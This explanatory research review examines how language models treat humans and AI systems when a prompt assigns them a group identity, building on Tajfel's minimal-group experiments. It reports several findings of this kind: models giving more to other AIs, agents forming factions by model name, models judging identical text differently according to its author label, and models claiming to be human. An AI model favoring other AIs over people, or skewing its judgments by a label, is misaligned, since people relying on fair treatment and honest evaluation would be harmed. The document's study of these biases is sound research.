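# Assigning a language model a human or AI identity to test whom it favors

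## Social identity experiments and how they were moved to language models

Assigned-identity experiments test whether a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, favors a group after a researcher tells it that it belongs to that group. The researcher states the model's identity in a sentence, gives the model a task involving members of two groups, and compares how it treats them. The groups can be based on team color, political party or model brand, but researchers are mostly interested in humans versus AI systems.

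Suppose a researcher tells a model "you are an AI assistant" and asks it to divide ten points between a person and another AI, and it gives six to the AI and four to the person. This one split proves very little, because the model may have favored a fellow AI, or may have inferred the purpose of the sentence and played the part. The researcher therefore repeats the task with the opening "you are a human participant". If the extra points now go to the person, the assigned identity predicted the direction of the preference. A model that was only playing the part would also switch, so the exact wording of the prompts matters. If the person gets more points under both openings, the model's training to serve people looks like the better explanation.

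The vocabulary comes from social psychology. A participant's *in-group* is the group the experimenter says the participant belongs to, and the *out-group* is the other group. *Favoritism* means treating one party better than another when the two differ only in group.

### The minimal-group experiments

Muzafer Sherif's field studies at boys' holiday camps had linked hostility between groups to real conflicts of interest, in which one group could win only if the other lost. Henri Tajfel, a social psychologist at the University of Bristol, removed the conflict to see whether any hostility remained. He described the results in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) and published a research paper with Billig and other colleagues in 1971.

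The participants were schoolboys of fourteen and fifteen. They guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen, or said which paintings they preferred from pairs by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he was in, such as the "overestimators" or the Klee group. They had assigned the groups at random, but the boys believed the assignment was based on their answers. Each boy then worked through a booklet of payoff matrices, which are tables of paired sums, to divide money between two other boys. He knew those boys only by code number and group name, and he could never award anything to himself. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* gives the unit of payment as a tenth of a penny and the number of boys in the first experiment as 64.

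Psychologists call this a *minimal group* because its members share only an arbitrary label, with no common history or interest. The design rules out the ordinary explanations for favoritism. Allocators receive nothing themselves, so they have no selfish reason to prefer either recipient. Friendship can't explain their choices because the recipients are anonymous, and grudges between the groups can't because the groups are new.

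The boys still favored their own group. According to a textbook chapter by Lumen Learning, they split the money more or less evenly between two recipients from the same group, but unevenly when one recipient came from each group. In their review chapter, *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) report that across several experiments, participants chose less generous options for two out-group members than for two in-group members, even though generosity to the out-group members would have cost the in-group nothing. They also cite a 1973 study by Michael Billig and Tajfel in which the experimenters told participants that the group assignment was random. Favoritism persisted, so it cannot have depended on a belief that people who like the same painter are alike.

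The minimal group effect has held up fairly well since. *Minimal Group Effect*, a recent teaching review by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study that found it in all 20 countries tested, though its size varied widely. The review also summarizes a 2017 meta-analysis in which identity salience, meaning how prominent the group is in a participant's mind, most consistently strengthened the effect. Reminding participants of norms of loyalty or competition also increased favoritism, while reminding them of norms of equality reduced it. A prompt that assigns a language model to a group can easily both make that group salient and hint at how a loyal member behaves.

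### Reading a payoff matrix

The matrices did more than register who received more. Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reproduces a standard one with thirteen columns. The participant picks one column, and the two recipients get the two sums in it. Four of the columns look like this when the in-group member has the top row:

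| Column | In-group member | Out-group member | In-group lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | +5 | 11 |
| 7 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 13 | 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

Each step to the right adds one point for the in-group member and two for the out-group member. Column 7 is the fair choice. Column 13 gives the most points both in total and to the in-group member, so a participant would pick it whether he wanted joint gain or only gain for his own side. Column 1 makes sense only for someone who wants his side to be ahead, since it gives the in-group member 12 fewer points than column 13 so that the out-group member gets 24 fewer. Researchers call this strategy maximum difference. Lumen Learning's example of a typical choice is a boy who picks column 2, which gives the in-group member eight points and the out-group member three, when he could have given both 13.

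A single choice can still be misleading, so experimenters also present the matrix with the groups swapped between rows. The last column then gives 25 to the in-group member and 19 to the out-group member, and participants with any motive except fairness would choose it. Across the two versions, participants who want gain stay at the right, those who want a lead over the out-group move from the far left to the far right, and those who want fairness stay in the middle.

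The size of the move gives a score called the "pull." Blank's hypothetical participant picks column 11 when the motives agree and column 4 when they conflict. Counting from zero at the left, these choices are 10 and 3 steps toward gain, so the wish for a lead has a pull of 10 − 3 = 7, on a scale that runs to 12. The same participant goes 10 steps toward a lead when the motives agree and 9 when they conflict, so the pull of gain against the wish for a lead is only 1.

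Tajfel and Turner concluded from such comparisons that maximum difference mattered more to participants than maximum in-group profit, and that fairness was also an influential strategy. Their conclusion describes averages, which can hide differences between participants. When Blank sorted 32 participants by their dominant strategy on this matrix, about half were fair and seven chose maximum difference in favor of their own group. The mean pull toward difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. He also points out that someone who picks columns at random will look fair, because random choices average out near the middle. Likewise, a language model's even average may come from fairness or from a failure to understand the table.

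### Social identity and self-categorization

Tajfel first proposed that the boys were following a norm of competition between groups, according to Hornsey's (2008) review of the field. This did not explain why they followed that norm when they could also have followed one of fairness. Tajfel and Turner proposed social identity theory in a 1979 chapter to answer that question. A person's *social identity* is the part of their self-image that comes from the categories they see themselves as belonging to. According to the theory, people want to think well of themselves, and they judge their group by comparing it with others. Money was the only basis for comparing the two groups in the laboratory, so a lead over the out-group could matter more to the boys than a larger sum.

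Self-categorization theory, which Turner developed afterward, addresses when people see themselves as group members, and of which group. Everyone belongs to many groups, and context makes one of them salient. The 1979 chapter already has examples: skin color was more salient in the United States than in Hong Kong, while language marked identity especially strongly in Wales, Belgium and French Canada. A language model that works with a person against a rival team likewise has at least two possible in-groups, its team and AI systems in general, and the theory does not determine in advance which one will be salient.

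The theory also requires that people have internalized the group membership as part of their self-concept. Tajfel and Turner write that it is "not enough that the others define them as a group". This makes the theory hard to apply to a model whose identity is assigned in a prompt, because that identity is defined by others.

Critics of the original experiments had raised a related worry about demand characteristics. The boys may have felt no attachment to the Klee group and only inferred that an experimenter who kept mentioning groups expected them to discriminate. Tajfel and Turner had three replies. First, an experiment on group membership cannot avoid mentioning groups. Second, in reports after the sessions, participants did not agree on an "obvious" way to behave, and the few who guessed the hypothesis did not always act on it. Third, even if a hint is enough to set off competition, critics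 would still need to explain why it does not lead participants to divide the money fairly or work together to get the most from the experimenter.

Only the first of these replies applies fully to language models. Developers train models to follow instructions, and the group label usually appears where instructions go. A model's account of its own reasons is also weaker evidence than a schoolboy's, because a model can produce a plausible account whether or not it describes what determined the choice. The third reply still has some force, although one obvious possible explanation for a model is that its training text is full of people who take their own side.

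### Identity in a prompt

An early large study of group bias in language models assigned them no identity. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are", about two thousand per model, and used a separate program to classify the results as positive, neutral or negative. In pooled results from the models that had not been further trained to follow instructions, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 percent higher after "They are". Human-written sentences from the kind of web collections used to train models showed the same biases, with odds 68 percent higher for positive sentences after "We are" and 69 percent higher for negative ones after "They are". Both biases grew sharply when the researchers trained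 some of the models further on partisan Twitter posts.

This is good evidence that models learn from human text to speak well of "us", but it does not show which group a model would treat as "us". The "we" in a completed sentence refers to the group of whatever speaker the text implies, which could be a company apologizing to its customers or a political party. To test whether a model favors a group as its own, the experimenter has to specify the group.

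Researchers usually assign an identity through the *system prompt*, text that a developer places before the conversation, often out of the user's sight, to set how the model should behave. The model processes it together with everything that follows. A *persona* is a description of a character for the model to adopt, which may include a job, nationality or political party. It can be as short as "you are a nurse from Leeds". Some systems make the description permanent. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), each agent, a model equipped to act over many steps, has a stored profile that fixes its identity and role.

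One sentence is enough to assign a model an identity because the model generates its answer from the text it is given and, unless the system adds a memory, keeps nothing from earlier runs. A researcher can therefore give the same model the same task twice, first as an AI and then as a human, with no trace of the first round in the second. Researchers cannot do this with people. Tajfel needed a sham test to place boys in meaningless groups, and he could not have erased a boy's memory of the first round and then convinced him that he belonged to the other group or was a machine.

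Developers train most chat models to describe themselves as AI systems, so the prompt "you are an AI" matches this training, while "you are a human" contradicts it. To avoid such role-play, *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) gave models only true identities when comparing humans with AIs and one model family with another. The human-AI prompt begins "You are an AI assistant taking part in a group study" and adds that some of the other participants are AI assistants and others are human.

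That choice limits what the comparison can show. An experimenter can vary the *assigned identity*, a statement of what the model is or which group it is in, and the *counterpart label*, a statement of what the other party is, such as "human" or "AI". Soffer and colleagues changed the label on the other participants and kept the model an AI throughout. Wang and colleagues likewise kept the allocator an agent and changed the description of the opposite group, which consisted of agents in one setting and supposedly of humans in the other. If a model in such a design treats AIs better, it may be favoring its own group, or it may have a preference for AIs that would persist even if it were told it was human. Only a design that varies both the assigned identity and the counterpart label can distinguish these explanations.

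When the groups are arbitrary, researchers can easily swap them. Soffer and colleagues placed models in Group Blue, then repeated the test with the colors exchanged. The results were nearly identical, which rules out a preference for the word "blue" as the explanation.

Researchers also need a *neutral baseline*, the same task with no assigned identity and no counterpart labels, to tell whether a model favors one group or penalizes the other. Soffer and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline may not be quite neutral when one group is human, since a model may assume that an unlabeled "participant" in a study is a person.

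### Points, agreement and judgments of quality

Experimenters have measured favoritism toward assigned groups in three main ways, all with precedents in work on people. Allocation follows Tajfel's booklets most directly. Wang and colleagues ran 64 agents, matching the number of boys in the first Bristol experiment, and had each choose a column from a two-by-thirteen matrix. The recipients were two in-group members, two out-group members or one of each, so the same-group pairs show how an agent behaves when favoritism is impossible. In their matrices, unlike the one above, any gain for one recipient means some loss for the other. A shift toward the in-group therefore shows which side an agent prefers, but not whether it would give its own side fewer points to stay ahead. A standing objection to allocation tasks is that a model gives up nothing by handing out points.

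The second kind of outcome is trust or agreement. The experimenter shows the participant other people's answers to a question and records whether the participant adopts them. Soffer and colleagues take their design from a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and others, in which people heard everyone around them give an obviously wrong answer. They went along with it 32 percent of the time when no groups were mentioned, 58 percent when the others belonged to their in-group and 8 percent when the others belonged to the out-group. Agreement is harder to interpret than a division of points, because a participant may follow a group it considers competent. For example, a model that rates AIs as better at arithmetic than people may copy an AI's sum for that reason rather than out of loyalty. This explanation is less likely when the whole group gives a wrong answer, but it is still possible.

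Judgments of quality raise the same difficulty. In one of Turner's experiments, 144 male undergraduates discussed an issue in groups of three and then rated their own group's work and that of another group. The experiment supposedly tested verbal intelligence, which the arts students believed was important for them and the science students did not. The arts students favored their own group more than the science students did. But the groups had produced different work, and some of it may have been better. With a language model, the experimenter can remove that doubt by submitting the same text twice, once under a human's name and once under an AI's, as long as the model has no memory of the first submission.

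## Telling a model it is human, an AI, or an AI allied with humans

The most direct way to test whether a model favors people or AI systems would be to give it the same task under three assigned identities: a human, an AI, and an AI on the side of humans. Each time, the model would divide ten points between a recipient labeled "human" and one labeled "AI".

Searches of research preprints and the web, including AI research forums, up to October 2026 found no study that ran all three conditions. The searches did not cover psychology and medical databases, so such a study may exist. Published experiments cover parts of the design. Soffer and colleagues assigned models only to their real group. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) had models play a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot, against either "another AI agent" or themselves, with no human condition.

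Wang and colleagues came closest to assigning a human identity, although they were studying AI agents. Their published profile makes each allocator a middle-school boarder with a name, an age and interests. Neither the profile nor the published task prompt identifies the allocator as an AI. In the setting with a human out-group, a model playing a schoolchild was therefore dividing points between a fellow student and a human. The model could have treated this as an AI dealing with people or as a child dealing with other people, and its choices would mean different things in each case.

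### Three accounts of an assigned identity

Under the *identity account*, a model identifies with the group named in the prompt and therefore favors it. This doesn't require the model to feel anything for the group. A sentence that places it in a group may simply make partisan patterns from its training text more likely in its answers. Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) interpret their results this way in *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, arguing that enacting a persona activates ways of thinking the model has already learned, so a short prompt can have broad effects.

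The findings in *Persona Setting Pitfall* (Dong, Chin and colleagues, 2024) fit this account well. The models tested favored liberals over conservatives by default, and this bias shrank when the researchers had the models adopt the disfavored group's perspective. They found the same for gender. If humans and AIs work like political parties, telling a model it is an AI should weaken or reverse any default preference for people. But asking a model to adopt a group's perspective is close to asking it to take that group's side.

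That objection has less force against *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), which shuffled model-family names among cooperating agents and found that the agents formed factions according to the announced names. Nothing in the task called for factions or rewarded them.

The *instruction account* explains the same switching without any group attachment, and it resembles the worry about demand characteristics in Tajfel's experiments. The sentence "you are a human participant" has no obvious purpose in a task about dividing points unless the writer expects it to affect the division, so the model behaves as a loyal human participant might. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, similarly writes of arbitrary groups that a free split "invites the model to act out its group membership". In those experiments, rewording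 a task in which the model lost nothing by giving changed the effect of a bare group label by three to five points out of ten, and a real attachment to the group should not depend so heavily on phrasing.

*The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026), which tests persona prompts as a way to reduce bias, also concludes that changing a prompt does not change a model's underlying bias. If so, a model told it is an AI could give more points to AIs without any change in its trained tendencies.

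The instruction account's weakness is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If the model favors its assigned group, the prompt hinted that it should, and if the model doesn't, the hint was too faint. Researchers can test the account by varying the category and the hint separately. For example, they could put "participant type: human" in a list of session details, between the date and the room number, where the model has little reason to act on it. The instruction account predicts that favoritism will mostly disappear in that version, while the identity account predicts that it will persist, as the schoolboys' favoritism did when they knew their groups were random.

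Developers train chat models to help the people who use them. According to the *trained-deference account*, this training shapes how a model treats anyone labeled human, whatever identity the prompt assigns. Soffer and colleagues suggest deference to human input as one reason their models did not discount human majorities the way they discounted other out-groups. Wang and colleagues propose that a "human-oriented norm" restrains an agent once it recognizes its counterpart as a person. Both teams offered these explanations after seeing their results, and neither tested them by changing a model's training.

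In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did change the training, though for a different purpose. They wrote four sets of synthetic documents from the same 1,625 scenarios of AI use, varying only the motive attributed to users, such as helping others or exploiting them. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on each set and then had the copies play a trust game. A player starts with $10 and decides how much to send to a partner. The amount sent triples, and the partner may return some of it.

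After training on documents about exploitative users, the model sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of keeping almost everything, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The gap was smaller for a second model, OLMo-3.1-32B, which sent $1.50 to a person and $3.50 to a device. Training can therefore make a model treat humans differently even when the prompt assigns it no identity, as the trained-deference account requires. The experiment cannot confirm that account, because the researchers trained the model on descriptions of users instead of rewarding helpfulness, and they never told it that it was human.

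One of their comparisons also bears on whom a model would defer to. After ten exchanges in which the partner had returned money generously, the copy trained on exploitative users sent $7.30 to a generic person but only $3.70 to a person described as a user of AI assistants. The copy trained on prosocial users sent about $8.60 to each. A model can therefore treat "a human" and "a user" differently. Training for helpfulness mostly concerns users, while the human recipient in an allocation task is a stranger who has asked for nothing.

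A model might therefore defer either to humans in general or to the people it serves as an assistant. If its deference depends on the assistant role, telling it that it is human would remove the reason to defer. It would then favor humans more when told it is an AI than when told it is human, the opposite of what the identity account predicts.

### What each account predicts

To make the predictions easier to compare, *favoritism* here is the number of points given to the human minus the number given to the AI. A positive score means the model favored the human, whichever identity it was assigned. Chen instead subtracts out-group points from in-group points, which suits arbitrary teams but would hide a general preference for people. On Chen's scale, a model that favors the human under both identities has a positive score when told it is human and a negative score when told it is an AI, even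 though its behavior has not changed.

| Account | Told human | Told AI | Told AI allied with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Favors the human | Favors the AI | Depends on who counts as the in-group |
| Instruction | Favors the human if the wording hints at taking sides | Depends on the role that the wording suggests | Favors the human |
| Deference to all humans | Favors the human | Favors the human | Favors the human |
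| Deference as part of the assistant role | Little or no preference | Favors the human | Favors the human |

Telling the model it is human does little to distinguish between the accounts, since most of them predict that the human will get more. Telling it that it is an AI is much more informative. If it then clearly favored the AI, that would be hard to reconcile with deference as the main influence. A clear preference for the human would count against the identity account, provided the model had accepted that it was an AI.

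The instruction account makes no fixed prediction for the told-AI condition, because "an AI" can suggest two roles. "You are an AI assistant" suggests a helper, who might be expected to put people first, while "You are one of the AIs" suggests a member of a team. The prompt that Soffer and colleagues used has elements of both, since it also mentions other "AI assistants like you". An experimenter could compare the two wordings directly. If the model favors a different side under each wording while the category stays the same, the wording affects its preference more than the category does.

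More than one account can be partly right. A model may lean toward people because of its training and also shift toward whichever group the prompt assigns it to. It would then have a positive score when told it is human, and a smaller or negative one when told it is an AI. In Chen's experiments, a few recent models split the points evenly under almost every condition. If a model always splits them five and five, an allocation task can't distinguish the accounts.

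### Why the alliance condition is hard to read

The sentence "you are an AI allied with humans" tells the model that it is an AI and also indicates which side it should take. If the human then gets more points, the model may have come to treat humans as part of its own group, or it may simply have done what an ally of humans is supposed to do.

Tajfel's experiments avoided this problem because he never told the boys whom to support. If he had told a boy, "You are in the Klee group, and you support the Kandinsky group," and the boy had then given the Kandinsky boys extra money, his choice would have revealed very little about the effect of group membership.

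The alliance condition has a closer counterpart in social psychology, the *common in-group identity model* of Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio. According to the model, people become less biased when they come to see two groups as one larger group, because their favoritism toward their own side then extends to former outsiders. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) gives "We are all Americans" as an example of such an identity. The paper distinguishes it from a *dual identity*, in which people keep their original group in mind alongside the larger one, such as feeling both Latin American and American.

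An AI allied with humans resembles a dual identity, since the model remains an AI and gains a tie to people. But a shared identity normally brings everyone inside, and the alliance sentence does not mention the AI that is to receive points. The model could reasonably think of the in-group in at least three ways:

- If the in-group is humans and their allies, and the other AI is not known to be an ally, the human should get more.
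- If the in-group is AI systems, the AI should get more.
- If both recipients belong to one human-AI team, group membership gives the model no reason to prefer either.

The identity account is therefore compatible with almost any result in this condition. The instruction account and both versions of trained deference predict that the human will get more, so even a large preference for the human wouldn't distinguish between these accounts.

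A better test of common identity would name the larger group without naming a side, as in "You, the human and the other AI all belong to Team Blue." Gaertner and Dovidio's model then predicts that a preference based on the human-AI boundary will shrink. It does not predict that an AI that favored other AIs will come to favor humans strongly, because the other AI is also on the team.

The theory has known problems when applied to people, and some would also apply to language models. Jeboda and colleagues cite research on *in-group projection*, in which members of one group treat their own traits as the standard for the larger group and look down on members who differ. A language model might still take "the team" to mean mostly its human members, since people wrote most of the text that taught it what teams are like. Jeboda and colleagues also discuss the "irony of harmony", the finding that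 a shared identity can make people feel warmer toward a disadvantaged group but less motivated to act on its behalf. Warm statements about a group are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the group gets.

Jeboda and colleagues' experiment shows a similar gap. They had 658 non-Latine White American adults discuss Latine immigrants, or an unrelated topic, with GPT-4o over five rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to emphasize a shared American identity, a dual identity or separate identities. Participants in the shared and dual conditions were less likely than the control group to see immigrants as a separate group. They also reported more willingness to act, but the researchers found no significant direct effect on behavior. The model was persuading people in this experiment, so the result cannot predict how a model would divide points. It does show that an experimenter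 can change how participants categorize others without measurably changing how they treat them.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher runs the allocation task many times under five openings and averages the results. All the numbers below are invented.

| Opening of the prompt | Points to the human | Points to the AI | Favoritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1 |
| "You are a human." | 7 | 3 | +4 |
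| "You are an AI." | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| "You are an AI allied with humans." | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| "You are allied with humans." | 7 | 3 | +4 |

The row where the model is given no identity still labels the recipients as human and AI, so it is not the fully neutral baseline. A run without those labels could only show preferences such as favoring the recipient listed first.

The scores for "you are a human" and "you are an AI" combine a constant lean toward people with a swing that depends on the assigned identity. The lean is the average of the two scores, (4 + (−2)) / 2 = +1, which is also the score when the model is given no identity. The swing is half the difference between them, (4 − (−2)) / 2 = 3, and is how far each identity moves the score up or down from the lean. Trained deference could explain the lean, and either the identity account or the instruction account could explain the swing.

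In the last row, the alliance sentence produces +4 by itself, when the model has no assigned category. This undercuts the conclusion that the alliance made the model identify with people. A researcher who ran only the three identities might draw that conclusion, because the allied AI would score +4, the same as the human, while the AI would score −2.

Without an alliance, adding the words "you are an AI" lowers the score from +1 to −2. When the prompt assigns the model a side, the model favors that side and scores +4 with or without those words. In this example, telling the model it is an AI changes its behavior only when the prompt doesn't assign it a side.

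The example's score of +4 is also well above what a common identity would produce. If the alliance had placed both recipients in one group, it should have removed the three-point swing and left the one-point lean, for a score of about +1.

A ceiling effect could undermine this reading. If the model had already given all ten points to the human with the alliance sentence, the AI category could not have raised the score, and a reduction might also be hard to detect. A split of seven and three leaves room for the score to move in either direction. The reading could also be wrong because equal averages can conceal different behavior. A model that always splits the points seven and three scores +4, and so does a model that gives all ten points to the human in seven runs out of ten and all ten to the AI in the other three. Researchers should therefore report the spread of answers as well as the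 average.

They also need positive evidence that the two alliance scores are equal, because failing to find a difference may only mean that they ran too few trials. Chen's analysis includes an equivalence test, which can provide this evidence. Chen sets a margin of one point in either direction and accepts that there is no effect only if the difference reliably falls within it.

The five openings still can't separate the identity account from the instruction account, because "you are a human" and "you are allied with humans" both raise the score from +1 to +4. Telling the model it is human may make it feel attached to humans as a group, or may work as a politer request to side with them. A *factorial design*, which combines every level of one factor with every level of another, would be more informative. The researcher could cross three identities (none, human, AI) with three statements about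 sides (none, allied with humans, allied with AIs), for nine prompts.

The most useful of the nine instructions are those in which category and side conflict, such as "you are a human allied with AI systems". If a model given this instruction awards the AI as many points as a model told it is an AI allied with AI systems, the side has overridden the category. If it consistently awards the AI fewer points, the category still matters despite the conflicting alliance, which would be good evidence for the identity account.

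Existing studies have used parts of this design. *The AI in the Mirror* combined its two descriptions of the opponent with system prompts that encouraged collective, neutral or selfish play, so it varied identity separately from behavioral instructions. *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) compared a user's persona plus an instruction to agree with that user, the same persona without the instruction, and no persona. The difference between the last two conditions measures the persona's effect. The persona described the user, but the same comparison works when it describes the model.

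### Controls for a sound test

Any extra sentence can change a model's answer, so the test needs a control identity that has nothing to do with the human-AI boundary. "You are a nurse from Leeds" would not work because it also tells the model that it is human, as do most jobs, names and hometowns, and the schoolchild profile that Wang and colleagues used. "You are participant 12 in Group Blue" is safer. Del Giudice and colleagues took a similar precaution when they replaced model-family names with colors, in case the names carried reputations. "Human" and "AI" carry far more associations than any brand name. If the Group Blue sentence changes the human-minus-AI score as much as "you are an AI" does, the AI category cannot explain the change.

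The control in the last row of the worked example should repeat the alliance wording exactly and remove only the identity. If the researcher compares "you are an AI loyal to humans" with "please treat people well", any difference could come from the word "loyal" rather than the identity.

The researcher should also word every prompt in several ways. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of how models share money with a recipient who has no say in the split, used several system prompts and several neutral versions of each task description. For assigned identities, some versions should draw attention to the boundary between humans and AIs, such as "you are one of the humans in this study", and others should mention the category only in passing. The results should be compared across versions as well as averaged, because if favoritism appears only in the versions that stress the boundary, the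 average will hide the best evidence for the instruction account.

Models can also prefer an option because of where it appears. In an allocation task, the researcher should list the human first in half the runs and the AI first in the other half. Wang and colleagues checked for this in one of their payoff matrices by swapping its two rows, so that high column numbers, instead of low ones, favored the in-group. The agents' choices moved to the opposite end, as expected if they were following the payoffs and not the column numbers. With both orders and four wordings, the nine prompts of the factorial design become 72 versions.

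Finally, the researcher has to check that the model accepts the identity. A chat model told that it is human may still treat itself as an AI, in which case an even split would not show how it behaves when it takes on a human identity. The simplest check is to ask the model what it is in a separate run with the same opening. Asking in the same run, before the allocation, would make the identity more prominent and could change the result.

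*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) checked whether prompts could make a model extroverted or introverted. The researchers gave each version a standard personality questionnaire ten times. The extroverted version scored the maximum of 5 every time, while the introverted version averaged 1.27. A separate model also classified the personality shown in simulated conversations. The prompts clearly changed the model's questionnaire answers, but a model that was just following an instruction would also score 5 every time. The prompts shifted other personality traits as well, including agreeableness. Telling a model that it is human could similarly change its general manner along with its group.

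A less direct check is to test the model's associations. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether models associated the model name in their system prompt with the category "Me", and repeated the test with false names. The same method could test whether a model told it is human associates "human" with "Me". An association test is harder to fake than a direct answer, though a model playing a role may keep playing it during the test.

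The condition with no identity needs the same check, because a model without an assigned identity may not treat itself as an AI. A forum post, *Should AIs have a right to their ancestral humanity?*, describes models that spontaneously claimed to be human in group chats with people and other models. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from an unusual setting. But if the model treats itself as human in some runs with no assigned identity, the +1 in the worked example could reflect a mixture of human and AI identities, and the researcher could not attribute all of it to trained deference.

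## Whom models favor when told nothing about themselves

The worked example assumed that a model with no assigned identity favors the human by one point. Several research teams have measured whom real models favor when the prompt leaves the model's identity open and only the other party changes. The direction of the preference depends on the task. Some experiments give the other party a counterpart label such as "human" or "AI". Others omit the label, so the model's only clue is the style of a text.

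### An early dictator game

In *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism*, Johnson and Obradovich (2023) had four OpenAI models play a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how much of a sum to share with a recipient. The sum was between 10 and 1,000 tokens, the units OpenAI uses to charge for its models. The recipient was one of the other three models, the human experimenter or a charity.

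Three of the models shared a median of 1 percent or less with every recipient. The most capable model, text-davinci-003, shared a median of 32 to 36 percent with other models, 22 percent with the experimenter and 24 percent with the charity. It therefore favored AIs over people, and Johnson and Obradovich compared its behavior to the altruism of animals toward their kin.

However, the prompts also differed in how the tokens would be used. If the model gave them to another AI, the experimenter promised to use them with that AI, but if it gave them to him, he promised to keep their value in cash. The model may have preferred spending on AI services to giving money to the person offering it.

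The prompts also contained clues to the model's identity. Each one included an offer to buy tokens "from OpenAI to use your services", which implies that the player is an OpenAI product, and the AI recipients had names like text-curie-001. The model could have been favoring its own product line over everyone else. The experiment dates from December 2022 and is now mainly of historical value.

### Literary passages with swapped labels

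More recent models showed the opposite preference when they judged writing. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in ninety-nine styles. They took thirty of the retellings from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same styles. Then 556 people and 13 models that were available by mid-2025 read a description of each style, the plain version and the two stylized passages, and chose the passage that matched the style better.

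One group of evaluators saw the passages labeled only "A" and "B". A second group saw them labeled with the correct authors, and a third saw them with the author labels swapped.

| Labels on the passages | People who chose GPT-4's passage | Models that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages are the same in every row, so their quality can't explain the differences. Moving the human label from Queneau's passage to GPT-4's made the models choose GPT-4's passage 34.3 percentage points more often, compared with 13.7 points for people. All 13 models leaned toward the human label, each more strongly than people did on average. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) reports a similar pattern among human raters, who had little preference without labels but preferred text marked "Human Generated" even when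 the researchers had swapped the labels.

The worked example's method of separating lean from swing also applies here. The models' two labeled results average (29.8 + 64.1) / 2, or about 47 percent, close to the 49.4 percent they reached without labels. Half the difference between the two labeled results is about 17 points. The labels therefore moved the models by similar amounts in both directions from a starting point of no overall preference between the texts.

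This still doesn't show whether the models penalized AI authorship or rewarded human authorship. Every labeled pair contained one passage labeled as human and one labeled as AI, so either effect would produce the same preference. Pairing a labeled passage with an unlabeled one would separate the two effects.

Queneau's prestige is unlikely to explain the bias. The original labels were unequal, since "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" names a celebrated author and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4" names a product. But Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" against "written by an award-winning AI", and the bias was about as large both times.

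GPT-4's writing might also have been unusual. In a second study, 14 models each wrote passages in all thirty styles and judged the work of every model, including their own. They chose the AI passage 54.5 percent of the time without labels, 39.9 percent with correct labels and 65.7 percent with swapped ones. The gap of 25.8 points between correct and swapped labels is smaller than in the first study but still large. It ranged across pairings of judge and writer from 70 points in favor of the human label to about 7 points against it.

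The label affected judgments even for a style with a rule that anyone can check. One of the styles, the lipogram, avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation contains no e's, while GPT-4's version contains nine. The models chose GPT-4's version in 28.9 percent of runs when it was correctly labeled as AI-written and in 63.9 percent when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it less often under the human label, 18.2 percent of the time compared with 38.7 percent under the correct one. Each percentage comes from fewer than 40 answers, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

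The models also gave reasons for their choices, and the reasons changed with the labels. In the Cockney exercise, models praised the heavy phonetic spelling in Wright's translation when it was labeled as human work. When it had the AI label, Claude Sonnet 4 called it "nearly incomprehensible". In the second study, the models chose a different passage in 32.5 percent of the 5,846 pairs of judgments in which only the labels differed. Haverals and Martin caution that the models wrote their explanations only after choosing.

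Haverals and Martin suggest two sources for the bias. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which may teach the models to defer to human judgment. This is a form of the trained-deference account. Training text may also mention AI writing mostly alongside criticism, so a model could learn to treat "AI-generated" as a sign of weak writing, like "first draft", without deferring to humans. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not vary the training. Their further suggestion that the bias may be intrinsic to the underlying type of neural network also goes beyond the evidence, because they tested no model trained without human preferences.

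### Advice and delegation

Many people expect humans to do better at literary style, but in numerical prediction, models can favor machines. In a controlled prediction task, an AI agent built on a language model gave less weight to human advice than to an algorithm's. It penalized human errors more severely, although the two advisers had comparable error rates. The trust it reported in its advisers also did not match how much their advice influenced it.

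The discount grew when the agent was told which adviser was human and the human's advice came second. A label can therefore strengthen such a bias, but the order of the advice also matters.

The result also depends on how the experimenter asks. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight models on whether they would delegate a decision to a "human expert" or an "algorithmic agent". They distinguish stated preferences, which a model gives when asked directly, from revealed preferences, which appear in its choice of delegate. The biases were inconsistent, so a model's answer to "whom do you trust more?" is a poor guide to whom it will rely on.

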